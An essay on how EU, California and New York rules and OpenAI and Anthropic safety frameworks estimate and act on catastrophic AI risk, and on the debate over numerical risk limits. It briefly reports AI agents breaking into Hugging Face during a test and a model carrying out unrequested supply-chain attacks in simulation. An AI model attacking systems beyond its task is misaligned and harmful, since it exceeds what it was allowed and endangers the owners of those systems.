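Most of the main laws and company policies on the most capable AI models have a company test what its model can do and act if the results cross a threshold the company set in advance. None of them sets a maximum probability of catastrophe. Someone still has to judge how risky a model beyond the threshold would be, so choosing the threshold involves an estimate of risk, even if nobody publishes it. The company also faces uncertainty when it decides whether a particular model has crossed the threshold.

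### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose models pose "systemic risk", roughly the most advanced models. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) offers these companies a voluntary way to show they comply. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the whole code, and xAI has signed only the part on safety.

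Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a company must estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk before it puts a model on the market. The company can choose the form of the estimate, including a probability distribution. The chapter's examples are a single word such as "moderate" or "critical", a pair of words ("unlikely" and "high impact"), and a pair of ranges, one in percent and one in euros.

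These forms differ greatly in precision. Suppose a company reports a 1% to 5% chance of damage between €1 billion and €10 billion. The expected loss is then anywhere from €10 million to €500 million, and the chapter doesn't specify which end of that range the company should compare with its limit. A rating of "moderate" gives the company even less to compare with the limit.

The company also has to divide each risk into tiers. It must define them by what a model can do, though it may also use estimates of risk. At least one tier must be one that its current model has not reached. The company then explains why keeping to these tiers makes the risk acceptable. It therefore chooses its own acceptable level of risk, but has to do so in advance.

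When it applies the tiers, the company must leave a safety margin for improvements to the model after testing, tests that missed some of what the model can do, and safeguards that people might get around. Suppose a company decides that a model able to solve 60% of a set of hacking tasks would be too dangerous to release. If better prompting might add 10 percentage points and later improvements another 5, the company should stop at 45%. This margin works like an upper bound, because the company acts on how capable the model might be rather than on its measured score. But the chapter only requires the margin to be "appropriate", so another company could allow 5 points in total, stop at 55%, and claim to have followed the same rule.

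Under the chapter, a company that finds a risk unacceptable may not proceed until it has dealt with the problem, which can mean adding safeguards or restricting, withholding or recalling the model. It must then assess the risk again. Its report to the EU's AI Office must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for going ahead would no longer hold. This requirement resembles the search for failure conditions in Robust Decision Making, and it gives the AI Office conditions to check later even if the original estimate was a word rather than a number.

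Companies must also forecast when they will have a model beyond the highest tier they have reached, and explain their assumptions. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and can draw on forecasts made with other companies.

Some company policies contain a "marginal-risk" clause, which lets the company accept more risk than it otherwise would if a competitor has already deployed a system that may be unsafe. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the AI Office told signatories to use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards. Under such a clause, the company estimates how much risk its own model adds instead of the total risk. Suppose one company's model has already created a 2% risk of a disaster, and a second company's model would raise that to 2.1%. The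 second company can call its own contribution small. If ten companies reason this way and each adds 0.1 percentage points, the total risk reaches 3%, even though each addition looks small.

### California and New York

California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a company's model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The definition sets a threshold for the harm but not for its probability, so a lawyer could argue that one chance in 100 is material, or that one in 10,000 is.

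Counting single incidents also leaves out harm that builds up across many attacks. SaferAI's simulated losses from ransomware against small companies reached $1.75 billion a year at the 95th percentile, but each attack would cause far less than $1 billion in losses.

According to the California Legislature's digest of the bill, a large developer must write, carry out and publish a framework for managing these risks. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. The law firm Davis Polk notes that the framework must explain how the developer sets its thresholds for catastrophic risk.

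New York has copied most of California's law. The New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* states that developers should take care in proportion to "the scale of the foreseeable risks". The governor signed the act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* finds that the two states use the same definition of catastrophic risk and require identical frameworks and transparency reports. Large developers will have to send New York a summary of their assessments of internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*.

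Neither state sets a level of estimated risk at which a company must hold back a model. Companies must disclose their estimates, and could comply by reporting either a 5% risk or a "low" one. Regular summaries could still help officials notice that one company is much more worried than another, but the companies would have to estimate the same harm over the same period, which the definition only partly ensures.

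### What OpenAI and Anthropic have promised

By November 2025, at least 12 companies had published safety frameworks, more than twice as many as a year earlier, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025).

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework rates a dangerous capability as High if it could make existing routes to severe harm worse, and as Critical if it could open up new ones. Models with High capability need safeguards before release, and those with Critical capability also need them during development. In cybersecurity, a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help would be rated Critical. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules, after its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test.

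OpenAI's 2025 framework defines "severe harm" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An incident that cost $10 billion and injured nobody would therefore be a catastrophe under California's definition but not severe harm under OpenAI's. Readers who compare the company's assessments with the state's summaries need to know which definition an estimate uses.

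Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Version 3 relies on Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out planned safety work, and Risk Reports, in which the company assesses the dangers of its models. Earlier versions had committed Anthropic to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor and Transformer reported that version 3 dropped this commitment, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. A high estimate in a Risk Report may still change what Anthropic does, but whether it leads to a pause now depends partly on how close its competitors are.

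| Instrument | Form of the estimate | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Probability and severity in words, ranges or a distribution, plus capability tiers | No release until the company finds the risk acceptable |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Assessments against the company's own thresholds | Publication, and summaries for the state |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Whether a capability is High or Critical | Safeguards before release, or during development as well |
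| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3 | Risk Reports | A decision by Anthropic, with no automatic pause |

### "Cannot rule out"

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. Reuters reported that the company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level. Two days later, it began releasing a version that refuses advanced hacking requests, and it limited the full capabilities to a small group of testers.

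OpenAI's August decision to pause worked like an upper bound. OpenAI only needed to judge that the evidence against Astra being Critical was too weak, not that Astra probably was Critical. In Lohn's terms, it acted on the plausibility of the claim rather than belief in it. Someone who put the chance at 10% could have agreed to the pause, as could someone who put it at 90%. A company that went by its best guess would have waited until Critical seemed more likely than not, which might have meant up to 25 more days of work under weaker controls. The alarm was correct in this case, but one case doesn't show how often the rule would raise false alarms.

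Anthropic followed the same reasoning in May 2025, when it put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could not clearly rule out that the model needed them. OpenAI also followed it in February 2026, when it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High as a precaution.

Nobody has stated how unlikely something must be before a company can rule it out. If testers give a model 30 independent attempts at a type of attack and it fails every time, its true success rate could still be as high as 9.5%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. After 300 failures the limit is 1%, and no number of failures brings it to zero. A company that accepts a limit of 10% will do far less testing than one that requires 1%, but both can say they have ruled the danger out. The calculation also assumes that the testers are as skilled as real attackers and the test resembles a real target.

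The phrase also describes a capability, not harm. The British government's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. The Next Web reported in September that in 29.2% of simulation runs, the model carried out a supply-chain attack nobody had asked for, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These measured frequencies are better evidence than a forecaster's hunch, but turning them into a yearly probability of damage would require estimating how people use the model, how well the safeguards hold and how real networks differ from the simulation.

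### "Low" and "very low"

Anthropic rates the risk from misalignment as "low" or "very low" in its system cards, the documents it publishes with new models. These ratings work like best guesses, unlike the phrase "cannot rule out". Each gives one judgement without a spread, so a reader can't tell how wrong Anthropic would have to be for the risk to be high.

People also attach very different numbers to such words. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, mention that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, considered herself an optimist because she put the probability of AI doom at only 15%. They would reserve the word for a figure about a thousand times lower. Intelligence analysts noticed the problem decades earlier, when 23 NATO officers gave widely varying percentages for the same everyday phrases.

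The gap between readings of "very low" grows when a company releases many models. Assuming the risks are independent, ten models together carry a risk of about 0.1% if "very low" means one chance in 10,000 per model, and 9.6% if it means one in 100. A published scale would settle which meaning applies. The UN's climate panel, for instance, uses "likely" for a probability of at least 66%.

A company's judgment about whether a model has crossed a threshold can be ambiguous in the same way. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. This could mean that the company thought a crossing was unlikely, or that it had ruled one out. Given the same test results, a company that only needs a crossing to be unlikely could go ahead,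 while a company that needs to rule one out would have to stop.

### How the International AI Safety Report words its uncertainty

The *International AI Safety Report*, which experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio write for governments, also expresses most of its uncertainty in words, but it often specifies what is uncertain. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the 2026 edition finds that AI can write laboratory instructions and help people fix failed experiments, which lowers the barriers to making biological and chemical weapons. It notes "substantial uncertainty" about how much this adds to real-world risk, since making such weapons involves practical obstacles that AI doesn't remove.

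This is more informative than "moderate risk". The experts are fairly sure what the models can do but unsure what follows from it, so a study of whether people can act on the models' advice would be more useful than another test of the models. This also shows a weakness in company thresholds, most of which are about capability and leave its link to harm implicit.

The first full International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025, said that experts disagreed about loss of control. Some thought it implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it moderately unlikely but severe enough to deserve attention. Reporting the three views separately avoids an average that nobody believes. But an official who would act on any risk above 2% can't tell from this description how many experts put the risk above that level.

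### Proposals for a numerical limit

In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung recommend that companies state how much risk is too much. They don't think risk estimates are reliable enough yet to decide each release by comparing an estimate with that limit. They recommend that companies use the limit to help choose capability thresholds, then make decisions mainly by testing for capabilities.

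Suppose, using invented figures, that a company will accept one chance in 10,000 per year of an attack that kills 1,000 people. Its analysts estimate that a model able to guide an amateur through making a certain toxin would raise the chance to one in 1,000 if released without safeguards. The company then sets a capability threshold at that skill and requires models that reach it to have safeguards that cut the risk at least tenfold. The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, so this method only moves the uncertainty to an earlier stage, when the company sets the threshold. But it makes the company write down what the threshold is for, so outsiders can criticise the reasoning.

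The three authors think that regulators should ultimately set the limits, and that the limits could be used more directly if estimates improve. Experts from government, industry, universities and civil society reached a similar position at a meeting. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025), which organised it, reports that numerical risk tiers clarify the link between dangerous capabilities and expected harm, and that systematic modelling in words should be used where numbers fail.

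*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), from SaferAI, proposes a scheme in which the developer models each route from a dangerous capability to harm and reports the result as an amount of harm and its probability. Independent experts audit the model. A regulator then compares the result with a tolerance that society has set in advance, and decides whether the company can deploy the system. Under the EU Code, the company makes both the comparison and the decision itself. The paper leaves politicians to set the tolerance and to decide whether the results should be public.

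The scheme is based on practice in other dangerous industries, all of which mix probabilities with fixed requirements. Nuclear engineers trace thousands of possible accidents and estimate how likely each is, a practice that spread after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. A reactor must also survive a list of specified accidents, such as a broken coolant pipe, however unlikely they are. An airliner must be able to climb after losing an engine at the worst moment of take-off. When the US Navy's programme for keeping submarines watertight certifies a boat, it requires measurements and test results and doesn't accept probabilities, because nobody can verify them.

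Touzet and colleagues conclude that AI needs fixed requirements too, and that some harms are so severe that their probability "must" be zero. Taken literally, that would rule out every current model, because, as they also explain, nobody can guarantee it. Developers train AI systems instead of designing each part, can't list all the accidents a general-purpose system might cause, and can't safely test a real loss of control. The comparison with other industries doesn't support a demand for zero either. The take-off requirement ensures that an aircraft can survive one particular failure, and passengers still accept a small chance of a crash. A more modest requirement would be useful, such as a rule that a company must be able to shut down every copy of a model within an hour and prove it in a drill.

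### One limit, opposite verdicts

A regulator who sets a numerical limit also has to choose which number from an uncertain estimate counts. Suppose the limit is one chance in 10,000 per year of a catastrophe, and two companies submit distributions over that yearly risk. Company A knows little about its model. Company B has studied its own model thoroughly. (Both distributions are invented and lognormal.)

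| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 12,500 |
| Mean | 1 in 7,400 | 1 in 12,400 |
| 95th percentile | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 10,500 |

Company A passes easily if the regulator uses the median, but fails if it uses the 95th percentile, which is five times the limit. The company can truthfully say it is 79% confident that its risk is below the limit. Company B passes on every measure, although its median is four times company A's.

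A limit on the probability of one event should be compared with the mean estimate, not the median, because only the mean matters, as with a single bet. Company A fails this test too, because there is a small chance that its risk is far above the limit. Using the median would also reward a company for not investigating the worst possibilities, since it could leave them in the tail, where they don't affect the median.

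Comparing the 95th percentile with the limit instead tests whether the company has shown with 95% confidence that the risk is below the limit. Company A then has a reason to do more research, since a better-informed estimate might pass. It also has a reason to ask experts who give narrow intervals, or a language model like the one that stood in for SaferAI's experts. An auditor who checks only the final percentile would miss that choice.

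The choice of experts can matter as much as the choice of percentile. In the adversarial collaboration, the sceptics' median forecast is about one in 64,000 per year when spread evenly over the years to 2100, and the concerned group's is about one in 350. Those figures are for all AI together, but a regulator applying the same limit would approve everything if it relied on the sceptics' forecast and nothing if it relied on the concerned group's.

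The limit also needs a scope, because a risk that sounds small for one company adds up across companies and years. If 12 companies each ran a risk of exactly one in 10,000 per year for 50 years, independently of one another, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 5.8%.

### Are the probabilities too unreliable to use?

Narayanan and Kapoor would reject such a limit for existential catastrophe, whichever percentile it used. They don't object to forecasting these risks as research, and they accept that companies may find the forecasts helpful. But they argue that a government must be able to justify restrictions to the people it restricts, and that in a liberal democracy it shouldn't rely on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If a government banned the open release of AI models, for instance, it would be asking people who benefit from those models to give them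 up because of a speculative danger.

Narayanan and Kapoor consider how a forecaster might justify a probability to a sceptic. The forecaster cannot estimate the chance of human extinction caused by AI by counting past cases, the method Knight's insurer uses. The usual substitutes, such as animal extinctions or the Industrial Revolution, provide no evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

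Forecasters can sometimes use a theory when they have no record of similar disasters. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that threatened civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extend the pattern to large ones. Physicists can also calculate, partly from nuclear tests, how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky long enough to ruin harvests. The danger from AI depends on technical progress and on how people govern it, and no physical law predicts either.

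Forecasters are then left with their own judgement. In the persuasion tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero. After reading the participants' reasons, Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that they were speculating much as anyone else would. A good record of forecasting elections or wars wouldn't help, because an AI catastrophe is so unlike those events.

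Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that no scoring system could expose a forecaster who exaggerates small risks. Imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, and the other does the same but never goes below 1%. They calculate that the two would need to make about a trillion forecasts before the first had a 95% chance of getting the better Brier score.

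The number of forecasts needed reaches a trillion mostly because the two forecasters are assumed to forecast different events. If both forecast the same events, their scores differ only when the true probability is below 1%, and about 80,000 forecasts are enough to tell them apart. If only events of that kind are chosen, roughly a thousand are enough. A forecaster who gives 1% to one-in-a-million events is even easier to catch, because if 300 independent events each had a 1% chance, there would be only a 5% chance that none of them happened. But nobody has 300 independent events that resemble an AI takeover. This lack of similar cases is the main obstacle, and the argument about scoring adds little to it.

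Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to forecast it. This selection bias is plausible, and it is harder to correct than in election forecasting, where results would soon reveal a group's bias. They also claim that some scoring systems push uncertain forecasters towards the top of their range, because a forecaster who gives a risk 0% and turns out to be wrong gets an infinite penalty. Their own footnote weakens this claim, since such a system rewards reporting the mean of one's distribution, which is the right probability to report for a single event.

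They set aside reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, because they think people who want to restrict freedom have to prove their case. That political view is defensible, but it isn't evidence that the estimates are too high.

### Replies to the argument

One reader of the essay replied that uncertainty weakens arguments against restrictions as well as arguments for them. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. If nobody can estimate the risk to within a factor of 100, it is hard to see how they can be confident about whether a restriction would raise or lower it. They promised to defend the claim in a later essay.

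The same reader questioned their advice that governments choose policies that suit a range of estimates and are "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible". The second condition rules out any policy that would not be helpful on balance if the lowest estimate were correct. The policy in the previous section's example would fail this test, although it is worth adopting whenever the risk is above 2%. Governments should start with measures that help in any case, but if they allow only those measures, they treat a high risk as if it could be ignored.

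Defenders of forecasting add that officials who refuse to write down probabilities still rely on them. Calling a risk "negligible" is a judgement about how likely it is, and a vaguer one than 0.1%. Numbers also make changes of opinion easier to follow. On the site Metaculus, the forecast that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, 13 days before the invasion, when commentators were still publishing confident articles on both sides. This is a good argument for numbers over vague words, but Narayanan and Kapoor already accept forecasts about wars. It provides no evidence that anyone can tell a 3% risk of extinction from a 0.03% one. The tournament's results support Narayanan and Kapoor on this point, since accuracy on its short-run questions was almost unrelated to people's estimates of long-run risk.

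The critics are right that nobody should treat 3% as a measurement. But their objection applies just as much to the thresholds that companies and governments use now, so it doesn't show that policy can do without such judgements. Whoever decided that a model rated Critical needs safeguards during development, and one rated High only before release, also had no past catastrophes or established theory to go on. The capability tests are more reliable than a forecast of extinction, but choosing which results should stop a release depends on the same kind of guess.

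Narayanan and Kapoor support forecasts of AI's capabilities and economic effects, because forecasters can build up a track record on such questions. The EU Code requires companies to make forecasts of this kind by giving dates for reaching their next risk tier. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that these forecasts need a meaningful definition of the outcome. Metaculus forecasters gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but the question defined parity by exam results in mathematics, physics and computer science, which are weak evidence of whether AI can do people's jobs.

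Another reader pointed out that a single probability of catastrophe usually includes the forecaster's guess about what governments will do, so even a better forecast wouldn't show a government how much a policy would change the risk. Astronomers can estimate the chance of an asteroid impact if nobody intervenes. AI has no obvious baseline of this kind, because companies make their systems more controllable as part of making them useful. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk at 5% because they expect strict regulation, but would put it at 15% without regulation. An official who took the 5% as a sign that regulation was unnecessary, and dropped it, would raise the risk to 15%.
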